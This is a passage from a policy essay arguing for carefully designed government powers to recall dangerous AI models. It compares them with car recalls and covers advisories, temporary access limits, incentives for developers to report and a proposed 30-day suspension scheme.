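| Refund | Fees for the service customers have lost | Fees to licensees, who repay their customers | Usually nothing to refund |

A hosted model is much easier to recall than a car, because the developer doesn't have to find anyone's address and can complete the recall in a day. But the recall could seriously harm customers, such as a hospital or a bank, that had built their systems around the model. The developer could move them to an older model, as Anthropic already does for requests that its classifiers block. The developer would still hold the weights, so officials should check its security after the service has closed.

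A regulator could inspect each company that has a copy of a licensed model. But if 19 of 20 licensees complied with a recall, the last copy could still do all the harm the government feared. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

The comparison with car recalls largely fails for downloadable weights. Car owners want the repair because a faulty air bag threatens them and their passengers, whereas a criminal who downloads a model wants to keep its dangerous capabilities. If 100,000 people have a copy, 10 of them plan to misuse it, and 98 percent delete it after a recall, the remaining 2,000 would probably include all 10. A refund would mean little for a free download. A government would do more good by making the developer help pay for defences, such as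 patches or better screening of DNA orders, than by asking for the files back.

### Responses short of a recall

A government doesn't need recall power to issue an advisory. Subaru's letter is a good model because it told owners exactly what to do while they waited. An advisory about a hacking capability could tell hospitals which kinds of equipment to disconnect from the internet. If officials have no such advice, they should usually brief the likely targets privately before warning everyone.

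Officials can also order urgent defensive work on systems they control. CISA already sets patching deadlines for federal agencies, and it could do the same after a capability report. It can't give that order to a private hospital, but the government could pay for help for private defenders. It could ration skilled staff much as replacement air bags were rationed in the Takata recall, and places with old equipment, many exposed systems and lives at stake should get help first.

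Limits on access are the closest equivalent to Takata's interim air bags. A developer could restrict the dangerous capability to vetted users or stop the model from running attacks on its own. These limits reduce the risk temporarily but do not eliminate it, so an agency that accepts them should set a date to test them again.

### Whether recall powers discourage reporting

A developer that expects a report to end in a ban has an incentive not to file it, or not to test for dangerous capabilities at all. The Fable 5 case will have strengthened this incentive, since it began with a finding by one of Anthropic's own partners. Other developers may now be more careful about which partners they allow to test their models.

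Product regulators also depend on companies' reports because, as a guide on the legal site Justia notes, firms often learn of a hazard long before the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does. Companies that fail to report can face civil and criminal penalties. Reporting is less frightening than it might seem, since the commission keeps reports confidential and many lead to no corrective action. CPSC says that under its Fast Track programme, which began in 1995, a company that recalls a product quickly can avoid a preliminary staff finding that the product is a substantial hazard. It is hard to judge how well these measures work because nobody can count the hazards that companies hide.

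Notice can be enough without a power to compel action when the people who receive it want to reduce the danger and are able to. The cryptography reports of 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward their own migrations by years without a legal order. But years of warnings about SS7 did little where phone companies had no reason to act, which supports the worry that notice without such a power changes nothing. A recall power matters most when a developer earns money from a dangerous model and other people would suffer the harm.

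Governments should have a recall power, but they should design it carefully to reduce the risk of discouraging reports. An agency could be allowed to suspend a model for 30 days after reproducing the finding, and would need a court's approval for a longer suspension. A developer that reported promptly would get the first chance to propose a remedy, and one that hid a finding would face a large fine. The agency should also test comparable models and apply the same restrictions to any that share the capability. Otherwise, the developer that reported would lose customers to a rival with an equally dangerous model, which would leave the public no safer.
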